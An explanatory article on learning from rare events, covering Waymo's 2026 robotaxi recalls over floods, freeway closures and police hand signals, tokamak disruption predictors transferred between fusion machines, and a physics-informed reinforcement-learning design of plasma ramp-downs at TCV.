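A robotaxi recall usually involves a software change or a ban on certain trips, rather than a garage repair. Waymo can make these changes itself because it owns all its cars, and then file a report with NHTSA.

| Defect | Month | Vehicles | Incidents | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | May | 3,791 | 1 | None |
| Freeway construction zones | June | 3,871 | 13 | None in the filing |
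| Closed freeway lanes | November | 4,488 | 11 | No collisions or injuries |
| Police hand signals | November | 4,488 | At least 1 | One collision |

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and carried on at a reduced speed. Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

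Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026), a Reuters report, places the incident in San Antonio during extreme weather. It also links to a late-May report that Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta because of floods.

Six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents.

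The amended filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes the remedy. New software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its information on planned closures and made more remote help available. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the software by 29 June.

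Even after the remedy, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to the recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates one group of these entries to 5 November, when three cars entered an active closure on Route 101. In another incident, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280.

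California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then also stopped freeway driving in its other markets. The company had no permanent remedy when it announced the recall.

After a car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and there was then a collision. A second Reuters report, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026), adds that Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

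Twelve of the thirteen construction-zone incidents happened on two days. A human driver's mistake at a confusing closure usually involves one car, but Waymo's cars run the same software and can repeat the mistake one after another. This makes the lack of collisions less reassuring. Even if all eleven incidents in October and November had been independent, the absence of collisions would be compatible with a collision in as many as 24% of such incidents.

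The incident counts also don't give a failure rate, because the filings don't include the number of closures the cars handled correctly. A fair comparison with human drivers would need the rate at which people drive into closed lanes as well.

### A simulated flood and a real one

In February, Waymo showed a simulated suburban cul-de-sac under standing water with furniture floating in it. In April, one of its cars drove into a flood. The demonstration shows only that the model can generate such a scene. Waymo has not disclosed whether it used simulated floods to train or test the software its cars were running in April, or how many real floods its cars avoided, so the April incident does not establish that simulated floods failed to prepare the cars.

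The two scenes also call for different decisions. In a cul-de-sac, a car moves slowly and can stop without much danger, but on a fast road in a storm, the traffic behind may hit a car that stops.

The car detected the water, so the flood was not a complete blind spot. The filing leaves open what went wrong afterwards, and the form's field for the cause is empty. At least three explanations fit:

| Possible fault | What would have happened | Would more simulated floods help? |
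|---|---|---|
| Perception | The car judged the water shallower than it was | Yes, if the simulator reproduces how deep water looks to the sensors |
| Priorities | The software gave too much weight to the danger of stopping | Only if training penalises entering deep water heavily enough |
| Rules | The software permitted slow driving through doubtful water | No, engineers would have to change the rule |

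The construction-zone filing is more informative but still ambiguous, because Waymo attributes the defect to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, some may have recognised the cones and driven between them to avoid another hazard.

Rivers reports that in the hand-signal case the cars failed to stay stopped. Waymo had described a similar fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars that had stopped for a school bus's flashing lights moved off while the lights were still flashing. In both cases the software detected a reason to stop but let the car move too early. It would need training on longer scenes, in which an officer disappears behind a van and the car has to keep waiting. More pictures of police officers would probably not correct the fault. Waymo has a version of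 the World Model that generates longer scenes with less computation.

Waymo had also identified hand signals as a difficult case before the recall. In August it gave an officer directing traffic at a collision as an example of a scene that needs its vision-language models, which use knowledge learned from text to help interpret images. Identifying and simulating a difficult situation are both useful, but neither guarantees that the car will handle it.

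Waymo could measure how much the simulated events help by training two versions of its software, one with generated floods and one without, and testing how each responds to real water on a closed track. If it has done this, it has not published the result.

### Waymo's case and its critics'

Waymo says in its defence that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers would over the same distance, and that none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision. The flood restriction took effect on the day of the incident, and the June software reached the whole fleet in two weeks, faster than any authority could retrain every human driver in California.

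The California regulator objects to failures that barely affect such averages. The cars kept entering construction zones, where workers, vehicles and equipment are present, and did so again after a recall meant to prevent it. The school-bus remedy may have failed similarly. NHTSA began examining in November whether it had worked, because most of the reported violations came after Waymo installed it. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have a more general reservation about Waymo's reliance on city roads it has mapped in advance.

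The evidence for Waymo's safety on city streets is strong. It is of little use for judging how the cars handle freeway closures, because the published comparison excludes freeways and a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything does not count as a crash. Even if freeways were included, one serious injury to a road worker would lower the reduction in serious crashes only from 95% to 93%. The regulator could reasonably intervene well before such an average changed.

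### Checking every plan on board

A company that cannot gather enough examples of a danger can use a second system to check the first one's output. In Waymo's cars, a separate AI-based layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block a path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

This suits rare events because rejecting a bad plan is often easier than producing a good one. A checker doesn't need data on elephants to reject a path that runs through a large solid object.

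The checker helps less when nothing solid is in the way. A path between two cones touches neither of them, so a purely geometric check would approve it. To block that path, the checker has to recognize that the cones close the lane, which the main software may have failed to do.

Suppose the main software proposes a bad path at one closure in 1,000, and the checker misses one bad path in 100. If the two fail independently, a car follows a bad path at one closure in 100,000. Now suppose half of the bad paths occur because both systems fail to recognise the closure. The checker then misses all of those and 1% of the rest, or 50.5% in total. A car follows a bad path at about one closure in 2,000, so the checker only roughly halves the rate of bad paths instead of cutting it by 99%.

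Waymo calls its layer independent but has not published how often the two systems fail together. It described the layer in August, and the closed-lane incidents began in October. If the layer was running on those cars, it either failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and did not block the path.

### Keeping out of the conditions

The other fallback is to stop driving where the data is inadequate. If e_c is the share of miles that a fleet drives in condition c, and p_c is the chance of a crash per mile in that condition, the overall crash rate is

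Σ e_c p_c.

Better training lowers p_c, while withdrawal lowers e_c. Withdrawal is especially useful for rare events because it works even when nobody knows p_c. If weather controls keep the cars away from 19 out of 20 floods, the risk from floods falls by a factor of 20, even though the cars handle water no better.

However, the condition has to be predictable. Forecasts give some warning of floods, and maps can include planned roadworks, but no map shows where the police are about to slow traffic. To avoid closed lanes, Waymo therefore had to stop using freeways altogether, even though nothing was wrong on the great majority of freeway miles. Trips are now slower and use streets with more junctions and pedestrians, so some of the risk moves to those streets.

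Withdrawing driverless cars from freeways also stops them from recording freeway closures in normal service, and there were already too few examples of these. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the California restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems. The company will have to demonstrate the corrections using test cars with a person at the wheel, closures staged on a track, or simulated closures.

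## Predicting plasma disruptions on a fusion machine that has had few

The operators of a new fusion machine can begin cautiously, at low power, much as Waymo could take its cars off freeways while it worked on a remedy. But they eventually need high power, where a disruption does the most damage, and they want a reliable warning system before the machine has had many disruptions. Older machines have had thousands, so several research groups have tried to transfer what can be learned from their records to other machines. These records come from real machines and so avoid the errors of a simulator, but fusion machines differ a great deal from one another.

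### Tokamaks and disruptions

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma away from its walls. A plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have separated from nuclei, and in a tokamak its temperature is more than 100 million kelvin. Light nuclei in the plasma fuse and release energy. Part of the magnetic field comes from a current through the plasma, which can reach millions of amperes. Existing tokamaks run in pulses called discharges, which last from under a second to a minute or more.

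In a disruption, the plasma suddenly collapses. *Disruption prediction with artificial intelligence techniques in tokamak plasmas* (Vega, Murari and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages. The plasma first loses most of its heat within about a millisecond. Its current then dies away over a few to a few hundred milliseconds. Common causes include too much radiation from the plasma, too high a density, and current flowing in the wrong parts of the ring.

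Existing machines usually survive disruptions, but ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, may not. Vega and colleagues expect that a disruption there could produce forces greater than the weight of an Airbus A380 and heat loads more than ten times those needed to melt the toughest available materials. According to ITER's *Disruption mitigation*, its plasma will store at least ten times as much energy as the plasma in present machines.

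ITER can therefore tolerate very few disruptions. Vega and colleagues give its limit as 5% of discharges at the full current of 15 million amperes. *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter limit of 1% at full power. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) reports that about 3–4% of routine discharges at JET, a large European tokamak, ended in disruptions. But when JET's operators used metal walls like ITER's and tried the two kinds of discharge planned for ITER, 80% of one kind and about 20% of the other disrupted, according to Vega and colleagues.

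### How a prediction triggers protection

ITER's main defence will be a system that fires small fragments of frozen hydrogen and neon into the plasma. The fragments turn the plasma's energy into radiation, which spreads the heat more evenly over the walls. ITER needs this system from early operation onwards (Jachmich, 2025, *ITER Disruption Mitigation System*). The system limits the damage but still ends the discharge, and the *Report of the US ITER Research Program Research Needs Workshop* (2023) notes that even a mitigated disruption reduces operating time. A false alarm ends a good discharge and may itself damage the machine.

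A predictor reads the machine's sensors every few milliseconds and outputs a score between 0 and 1. When the score crosses a threshold, the control system fires the pellets. *Time Series Viewmakers for Robust Disruption Prediction* (2024) describes a version that ignores brief spikes. Before the pellets fire, the score has to stay above an upper threshold for a set number of steps, and the count restarts if the score falls below a lower threshold.

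The alarm must also come early enough for the pellets to work, so researchers count a late alarm as a miss. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) uses 40 milliseconds as the minimum warning time for ITER. A longer warning would allow a gentler response, such as a learned shutdown.

A lower threshold catches more disruptions but raises more false alarms. To compare predictors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUC, the area under a curve. Across all thresholds, the curve plots the share of disruptions detected against the share of normal discharges that set off an alarm. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen disruptive discharge gets a higher peak score than a randomly chosen normal one.

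For example, suppose the predictor's scores peak at 0.9 and 0.4 for two disruptive discharges, and at 0.6 and 0.1 for two normal ones. The disruptive discharge has the higher score in three of the four disruptive-normal pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1.

### Three tokamaks, one of them treated as new

*Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks* (Zhu, Rea and colleagues, 2020) used recordings from C-Mod and DIII-D in the United States and EAST in China. C-Mod is a small machine with a very strong magnetic field. DIII-D is larger and has carbon walls, while EAST has superconducting magnets and walls of several materials. Disruptions were common on all three machines. They ended 692 of the 3,343 training discharges from C-Mod, 732 of the 5,286 from DIII-D and 2,301 of the 8,296 from EAST.

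Their network reads 12 signals, such as the plasma's density and position, at ten consecutive moments. The team trained it to recognise the unstable phase before a disruption. They defined this phase as the last 75 milliseconds on C-Mod, 400 on DIII-D and 500 on EAST. In testing, an alarm counted only if it came at least 50 milliseconds before the disruption.

The team treated two machines as existing and the third as new. Since a plasma that is safe on one machine may be slightly unstable on another, they softened the labels on borrowed data. When EAST was the new machine, a normal discharge from C-Mod or DIII-D had a target score of 0.09 instead of 0. This raised the AUC from 0.788 to 0.806 when the training set contained no EAST discharges. The main results for EAST were:

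| Training discharges from EAST | Training discharges from C-Mod and DIII-D | AUC on EAST |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.806 |
| 10 disruptive, 10 normal | All | 0.837 |
| 20 disruptive, all 5,995 normal | 1,424 disruptive only | 0.959 |
| All 2,301 disruptive, all 5,995 normal | None | 0.973 |
| All 2,301 disruptive, all 5,995 normal | 1,424 disruptive only | 0.983 |

The predictor in the first row ranked about one in five pairs of discharges in the wrong order, and the predictor in the third row about one in 24. The third-row predictor used fewer than 1% of EAST's disruptions, but its AUC was only 0.024 below the best. Performance fell when the team removed the 20 EAST disruptions, when it removed the borrowed disruptions, and when it removed half of EAST's normal discharges.

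The first row slightly overstates how well the predictor would work on a machine that has never run. Zhu and colleagues scaled each signal using its average and spread over the whole dataset from the machine that produced it, so the predictor appears to have relied on summary statistics from EAST, which a new machine would not have.

Transfer to the other two machines worked less well:

| New machine | No training discharges of its own | 10 disruptive and 10 normal | All its own discharges, none borrowed |
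|---|---|---|---|
| EAST | 0.806 | 0.837 | 0.973 |
| DIII-D | 0.659 | 0.765 | 0.947 |
| C-Mod | 0.588 | 0.631 | 0.801 |

Disruptions on C-Mod were hard to predict even with all of the machine's own data. When the team grouped its recordings by similarity, about 40% of the disruptive sequences remained mixed with normal ones. Most of these disruptions occurred when molybdenum from C-Mod's walls got into the plasma and cooled it within a few tens of milliseconds. A predictor that needs 50 milliseconds' notice has little chance of catching such an event in time. With no discharges from the new machine, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.81, and the operators of a machine that is actually new would not know in advance what value to expect.

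### Why borrowed normal discharges did harm

Adding disruptions from other machines to the training data improved the EAST predictor, both when that data included 20 EAST disruptions and when it included all 2,301. Adding the 7,205 normal discharges from C-Mod and DIII-D made the predictor worse in both cases.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether this happened only because normal discharges already outnumbered disruptive ones. They cut EAST's normal discharges to 1,998, fewer than its disruptive ones. Adding disruptive discharges from other machines still improved the predictor, and adding 1,424 normal ones still made it worse. The pattern was the same when the other machines were the targets, although data from elsewhere made little difference for C-Mod once the predictor had all of C-Mod's own data.

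The researchers conclude that disruptions on different machines share warning signs, while normal operation differs between machines. One such sign is internal inductance, which measures how far the current has concentrated in the centre of the plasma. It tends to rise before disruptions on several machines, but its usual level varies. The average in the data was 1.02 on DIII-D and 1.40 on C-Mod. A reading of 1.40 is ordinary on C-Mod but nearly two standard deviations above average on DIII-D, so a network that learned from C-Mod to treat it as safe could miss a warning on DIII-D.

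Rescaling each signal removes this difference, but not differences in how the signals vary together. When the same readings are safe on one machine and dangerous on another, they add to the joint error in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

Operators of a new machine should train the predictor on that machine's own normal discharges and borrow mainly disruptions from other machines. They will produce normal discharges anyway, but the 20 disruptions are harder to obtain. If 1% of ITER's full-power discharges disrupted, 20 disruptions would take about 2,000 discharges. Twenty may also be too few to include every kind of disruption. A kind that makes up 5% of disruptions has a 36% chance of being absent from a random sample of 20.

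### Adapting a predictor with ten disruptions

A research group at J-TEXT, a small tokamak in Wuhan, has tried to reduce the number further. In *Transferable Cross-Tokamak Disruption Prediction with Deep Hybrid Neural Network Feature Extractor*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 494 J-TEXT discharges, 189 of them disruptive. Its lower layers detect short patterns, such as the oscillations of a growing magnetic disturbance, and its upper layers combine these over time to predict whether a disruption is coming. The team kept the weights of the lower layers fixed and fine-tuned the rest on ten disruptive and ten normal discharges from EAST, the target tokamak.

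Fine-tuning the J-TEXT network on 20 EAST discharges, with part of the network frozen, worked almost as well as training a network on 1,896 EAST discharges, 355 of them disruptive. Using the J-TEXT network on EAST unadjusted was worse than training a new network on the 20 EAST discharges alone. Mixing those 20 with the J-TEXT data helped only slightly, because the J-TEXT examples swamped them. Fine-tuning avoids this by training on the EAST discharges separately, and freezing protects the general patterns learned from J-TEXT, which such a small sample could easily distort.

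The comparison with the full EAST network slightly favors the transferred model. All the training discharges came from earlier experiments than the test discharges, and the full network raised extra false alarms because the machine's operation had changed in between. The transferred model's result also depends on one random choice of 20 discharges, and a different 20 might have produced a better or worse result.

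Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-tokamak Disruption Prediction based on Physics-Guided Feature Extraction and domain adaptation*, relied more on physics. They converted the raw signals, 90 channels on J-TEXT and 65 on EAST, into the same 25 quantities, such as the strength of a magnetic disturbance or the lopsidedness of the X-ray emission. They then altered the J-TEXT data to resemble EAST's with a method called CORAL:

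X_new = X C_S^(−1/2) C_T^(1/2).

X is a table with one row for each millisecond of J-TEXT data and one column for each quantity. C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the source (J-TEXT) and the target (EAST), which describe how much each quantity varies and how the quantities vary together. The first factor removes J-TEXT's pattern of variation, and the second imposes EAST's. For a single quantity with a standard deviation of 2 on J-TEXT and 6 on EAST, the formula multiplies each value by three.

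Ordinary CORAL does this for all the data at once. Shen and colleagues applied it to disruptive and normal data separately, which worked much better:

| Method | EAST discharges used | AUC | Disruptions detected | Normal discharges with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing the data | 10 disruptive, 100 normal | 0.764 | 73% | 28% |
| Ordinary CORAL | 10 disruptive, 100 normal | 0.797 | 91% | 47% |
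| Separate CORAL | 10 disruptive, 100 normal | 0.890 | 90% | 26% |
| EAST data only | 355 disruptive, 1,541 normal | 0.936 | 93% | 16% |

With no EAST data, the AUC was 0.642. Separate CORAL closed most of the gap to the full EAST predictor, which is impressive because the team had to estimate the 325 variances and covariances of 25 quantities on EAST from only ten disruptions.

The detection rates would be harder to reproduce on a new machine. For each predictor, the team chose a threshold that gave at least 90% detection where possible, and the thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.93. Operators with ten recorded disruptions could not tell with any precision which threshold gives 90% detection.

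The study also complicates Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that disruptions are what machines have in common. After conversion and scaling, the normal data from J-TEXT and EAST matched well in 14 of the 25 quantities, but the disruptive data in only nine. Separate CORAL raised the number of matches in the disruptive data to 17. Some warning signs are even reversed between the two machines. Before a disruption, the plasma tends to drift towards the outside of the ring on J-TEXT and towards the inside on EAST, perhaps because the control systems differ. Disruption data from another machine may still help because enough of the other signs agree, but how far they agree depends on the machines and on how researchers process the signals.

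### When a thousand extra discharges made things worse

The J-TEXT group later ran a direct test of negative transfer. Zheng, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *Disruption Prediction for Future Tokamak Reactors from Different Perspectives*, trained predictors on either two or 20 EAST discharges, half of them disruptive, with and without 1,021 discharges from J-TEXT. They also tried two ways of building in physics. One penalised predictions that contradicted known limits, such as the maximum safe density. The other made the network reconstruct known warning signs as an additional task. The scores, on which higher is better, were:

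| Physics built in | 2 EAST | 2 EAST + J-TEXT | 20 EAST | 20 EAST + J-TEXT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known limits | 0.836 | 0.803 | 0.890 | 0.945 |
| Reconstructed warning signs | 0.804 | 0.776 | 0.905 | 0.948 |
| None | 0.799 | 0.809 | 0.876 | 0.921 |

With 20 EAST discharges, adding J-TEXT data improved every predictor. With two, it worsened both predictors that used physics and slightly improved the one that did not. The team's explanation is that two discharges are too few to learn how J-TEXT's data should map onto EAST's, so the network learns false correspondences. The best choice with two discharges was to leave out J-TEXT and rely on known limits. However, the differences are small, and results from two training discharges probably depend heavily on which two are used.

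Making data portable between machines can also worsen predictions. Croonen, Amaya and Lapenta (2020), in *Tokamak disruption prediction using different machine learning techniques*, converted ten measurements from JET into six quantities meant to be comparable across machines. They trained and tested five kinds of predictor on JET alone, so no transfer took place. Every predictor did worse with the portable inputs, with F1 scores falling by between 0.05 and 0.15, evidently because the conversion discarded useful information.

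An alternative is to learn mostly from the new machine as it runs. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues described a network that learns to reproduce normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when it reproduces current readings badly. It starts with J-TEXT data and retrains regularly on the latest EAST discharges. It detected 86% of EAST's disruptions and raised false alarms in 6% of normal discharges. The team say false alarms are still too frequent in the early stages.

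Vega and colleagues report even better results without a source machine. Their predictor for JET started with one disruptive and four normal discharges and retrained on its mistakes. It detected more than 99% of disruptions, with under 1% false alarms. This is a serious argument against putting much effort into transfer. But the predictor made its mistakes on recorded discharges, whereas on ITER a disruption missed while the predictor was still learning could damage the machine. The recordings also show how every discharge ended. On a working machine, an alarm stops the discharge, so no one learns whether it would have disrupted, just as no one learns whether a car would have crashed if its test driver brakes.

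### Simulated disruptions for a machine with none

Liu and colleagues tried to avoid using any real disruptions from the target machine. They reversed the direction of transfer, with EAST as the source and J-TEXT as the target, and used a physics simulation to generate the missing target data.

Researchers used a network with one branch for rapid magnetic signals and another for slower ones, such as X-ray emission and plasma current. They first trained it on 18 million unlabelled segments from EAST to match magnetic and slower signals recorded at the same moment, then trained its final layers to recognise EAST's disruptions. On 1,596 discharges from J-TEXT, it was right 50% of the time. A network trained without the matching stage was right only 26% of the time, because it raised a false alarm in 91% of normal discharges.

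Next they simulated J-TEXT's plasma with NIMROD, a program that treats plasma as an electrically conducting fluid. In some runs they injected impurities until the plasma collapsed, and in others they disturbed it slightly and it stayed stable. The simulation produces temperatures, densities and magnetic fields throughout the plasma, but a predictor receives only sensor readings. So the team calculated what J-TEXT's X-ray detectors, magnetic coils and laser instruments would have recorded, which are called synthetic diagnostics. They sampled each run at 12 positions around the ring to get 12 slightly different examples.

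Adding these simulated signals directly lowered the predictor's accuracy from 50% to 39%. The signals were too clean, and the network learned to treat the ordinary noise in real discharges as a warning sign.

The team then made the simulated signals look more like measurements. Any signal is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its timing). They kept the simulated phases φ(f) and replaced the amplitudes with the average Ā(f) from real EAST disruptions:

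x_new = F⁻¹[Ā(f) e^(iφ(f))],

where f is frequency and F⁻¹ adds the waves back together. They hoped that the phases would preserve the development of the instability and the amplitudes would supply realistic noise. Finally, they used a version of CORAL to align the covariances of the network's internal features.

| Training | Disruptions detected | Normal discharges with a false alarm | Discharges classified correctly |
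|---|---|---|---|
| EAST only | 79% | 56% | 50% |
| With raw simulated signals | 92% | 73% | 39% |
| With adjusted simulated signals | 69% | 45% | 57% |

Liu and colleagues describe the last column as the rate of accurate early warnings, but it also counts normal discharges that rightly caused no alarm. Of the 1,596 discharges, 1,300 were normal, so a predictor that never raised an alarm would have been right 81% of the time. With the adjusted signals, the predictor raised about 140 fewer false alarms but missed about 30 more disruptions.

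Much of the gain may come from raising fewer alarms. Ignoring a random fifth of the EAST-only predictor's alarms would cut its false-alarm rate to 45% and its detection rate to 63%. The new predictor detected 69% at the same false-alarm rate, which is better than ignoring alarms at random, but raising the old predictor's threshold might have done as well. Comparing the two predictors' AUCs would show whether the new one is better at telling disruptive discharges from non-disruptive ones.

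The method may also need real data, because the team describe its last alignment step as comparing simulated data with real data from J-TEXT. The real data needs no labels, but a machine that has never run has not produced any.

### Far from what ITER needs

Suppose 1% of a machine's discharges are heading for a disruption. In 1,000 discharges, the predictors would do roughly as follows:

| Predictor | Disruptions caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
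|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, no real disruptions from the target | 7 | 446 | 1 in 66 |
| Shen and colleagues, ten disruptions from the target | 9 | 253 | 1 in 29 |
| JET's own predictor, at 98% detection and 2% false alarms | 10 | 20 | 1 in 3 |

The last row uses the rates Vega and colleagues report for the best predictor in JET's control system, which was trained on plenty of JET data. Neither transferred predictor would be usable in this form, because one would needlessly end nearly half of all good discharges and the other a quarter.

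Missed disruptions are the greater danger if ITER's plasma turns out to be unstable. If 20% of discharges were heading for a disruption, as in one of JET's trials, the predictor would have to detect 95% of them to limit unmitigated disruptions to 1% of all discharges. If it detected only 69%, about 6% of all discharges would have an unmitigated disruption.

The test machines also run at much lower currents than ITER will. A typical discharge carries about 0.2 million amperes on J-TEXT and 0.45 million on EAST, compared with 15 million at ITER's full current. Zhu and colleagues argue that their three machines together cover many of ITER's features, such as superconducting magnets and metal walls, but none approaches its scale. Liu and colleagues' transfer was from EAST to the smaller J-TEXT, while ITER needs transfer from smaller machines to a larger one.

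Disruptions tend to develop more slowly on larger machines, so an alarm that comes too late on J-TEXT might come in time on ITER.

ITER could also transfer data from its own milder operation. Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by sorting discharges into five classes by plasma current and training mainly on the lower ones. Adding ten discharges from the highest class improved predictions for that class. Operators could gather disruptions at low current, where they do less damage, and would need only a few at high current. But at full power, fusion reactions will partly heat ITER's plasma, and Liu and colleagues warn that this could cause kinds of disruptions that no earlier data contains.

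## Shutting down a fusion plasma after five relevant examples

Operators have to end every discharge, whether or not an alarm has gone off. They do this with a ramp-down, lowering the plasma's current and heat until a disruption could do little damage. But the ramp-down often brings the plasma closer to instability. In a recent high-performance campaign at JET, most disruptions happened during the ramp-down.

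In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) tried to design safer ramp-downs for TCV, a small tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. They focused on plasmas with high pressure and a density near the limit, which a power plant would need. TCV's records contained hundreds of ramp-downs from milder plasmas but only five from plasmas of this kind, all incomplete. The transfer was therefore from milder to more severe conditions on the same machine, which avoided the differences in size, walls and sensors that make transfer between tokamaks hard.

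### Why a ramp-down is delicate

A plasma is likely to disrupt if its density is too high for its current. Physicists measure this with the Greenwald fraction,

f = πa²n/I,

where a is the plasma's minor radius (half its width) in metres, n is its density in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, and I is its current in millions of amperes. The limit is roughly f = 1, although physicists do not fully understand it.

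The plasmas in this experiment had a minor radius of about 0.21 metres and a current of 0.14 million amperes. At a density of 0.8, that gives f = 0.79. If the operators halved the current before any particles had left, f would double to 1.58. Because particles leave slowly, there is a limit to how fast the operators can safely lower the current.

The remaining options are also limited. Shrinking the plasma lowers its safety factor, which describes how the magnetic field winds around the ring, and a low safety factor makes other instabilities more likely. A tall plasma can slip up or down into the wall within milliseconds, an accident called a vertical displacement event. Reducing the heating eventually makes the plasma drop out of its high-confinement mode, after which it loses heat much faster. Existing simulators have to make assumptions about when that drop happens, so they are unreliable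 for ramp-downs.

### Physics equations with learned parts

Wang and colleagues built a model from simple physics and filled the gaps with small neural networks. Its equation for the plasma's stored energy W is

dW/dt = P − W/τ + I²N₁ − nVN₂.

P is the external heating, and W/τ is the rate at which heat leaks out. The last two terms are the heat produced by the plasma's current and the power the plasma radiates, where V is the plasma's volume. N₁ and N₂ are the outputs of a neural network. A similar equation tracks the number of particles.

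The confinement time τ describes how long the plasma holds its heat. The model calculates it as a product of powers of the current, density, heating and other quantities,

τ = c I^α n^β P^δ … × N₃,

with an extra factor in high-confinement mode. Training sets the constant c, the exponents and the network that produces N₃. The team restricted N₃ to between 0.75 and 1.25, so the network can adjust the formula by at most a quarter.

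This structure reduces the data needed. A plain neural network would have to learn from examples that heating raises the stored energy and that a hotter plasma has more heat to lose, but the equation already contains both facts. If leakage dominates, the energy falls by 63% in each period τ whatever its starting value, so data from a mild plasma can help to predict a more energetic one. The model also calculates the Greenwald fraction and the safety factor from formulas, which need no training data. In MIT's *New prediction model could improve the reliability of fusion power plants*, Wang says a plain network would need "an ungodly amount of data". Earlier networks without built-in physics often needed thousands of discharges.

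The model also does not have to learn what a disruption looks like. It predicts energy, density and a few other quantities, and every ramp-down provides measurements of these, whether or not it ends in a disruption. The researchers add knowledge about disruptions separately, by setting limits. This largely avoids the shortage of accident data, but only if staying within the limits prevents disruptions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the limits and disruptions is sometimes weak.

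The team trained the model on 311 discharges, including the five relevant ones, and kept 131 others to check it. In training, the model started from the recorded state of a plasma, received the operators' recorded actions and predicted the rest of the ramp-down. The training algorithm then adjusted the model to reduce the difference between its predictions and the measurements.

Next, the team fine-tuned only the confinement formulas on 44 discharges with currents of up to 200,000 amperes and froze everything else, much as the J-TEXT group had frozen part of its network. On the 131 other discharges, most predictions were within tens of percent of the measurements, but the worst 5% could be far off. The team had too little data to set any aside for checking the fine-tuned version, so the experiment itself served as the test.

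### Designing the ramp-down in advance

The researchers then used the model as a simulator for reinforcement learning. The policy chose the heating power and how quickly to change the plasma's current, width and height. Its only input was the time, so training produced a fixed schedule, which they entered into TCV's control system before the discharge.

The reward at each moment was

r = −c_t − c_W W − c_I I − c_s S − c_h H.

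The first three terms penalise time, stored energy and current, and they no longer apply once the plasma reaches the goal of 500 joules and 40,000 amperes. S and H represent violations of soft and hard limits. A Greenwald fraction above 0.8 breaks a soft limit, and one above 1 breaks a hard limit. The penalty weight for hard limits is 50 times that for soft limits.

The model could simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs a second on a single graphics processor. Each simulated plasma was slightly different, as in domain randomisation for legged robots. Half started in high-confinement mode. The team also varied the starting energy and density, the confinement times (by about 7.5%) and the radiated power (by about 50%). They based some of these ranges on measured errors and chose others by judgement.

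A robot can sense that the ground is slippery and adjust its steps, but a fixed schedule has to work for every plasma it is used on. A schedule that kept every simulated plasma within limits would probably be very slow, which carries its own risks. The team therefore applied a penalty only if more than 5% of the simulated plasmas crossed a limit. That tolerance is reasonable on a small research machine, but ITER can tolerate far fewer disruptions, so its designers would probably need a lower threshold. They would then depend more on the extremes of the assumed ranges, where they have the least data.

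*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022) had already described a learned policy that controlled the current, shape and position of real plasmas in TCV and returned them to a safe state for shutdown. But Wang, So and colleagues write in *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (2024) that the physics of shape control is unusually well understood. Ramp-downs also involve turbulence, which is very hard to simulate.

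The 2024 paper gives the main argument for designing schedules in advance. Engineers can read a schedule and test it in a more detailed simulator before they use it, whereas a live policy usually needs trial and error on the real machine. However, a schedule cannot respond if, say, a heating beam fails halfway through.

### Nine discharges

Before the experiment, TCV's operators had tried two ramp-downs of this kind without the new method. Both disrupted at about 80,000 amperes and 4,000 joules. The team then ran nine discharges with optimised schedules:

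| Discharge | Starting current | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140,000 A | Reached the goal, then disrupted; the plasma did not keep to its planned shape |
| 2 and 3 | 140,000 A | Spent on an old software fault that had caused the shape errors |
| 4 | 140,000 A | Disrupted after a vertical displacement event |
| 5 | 140,000 A | Ended at low current and energy |
| 6 and 7 | 140,000 A | Ended below the goal current, faster than the old ramp-downs |
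| 8 and 9 | 170,000 A | Ended below the goal current |

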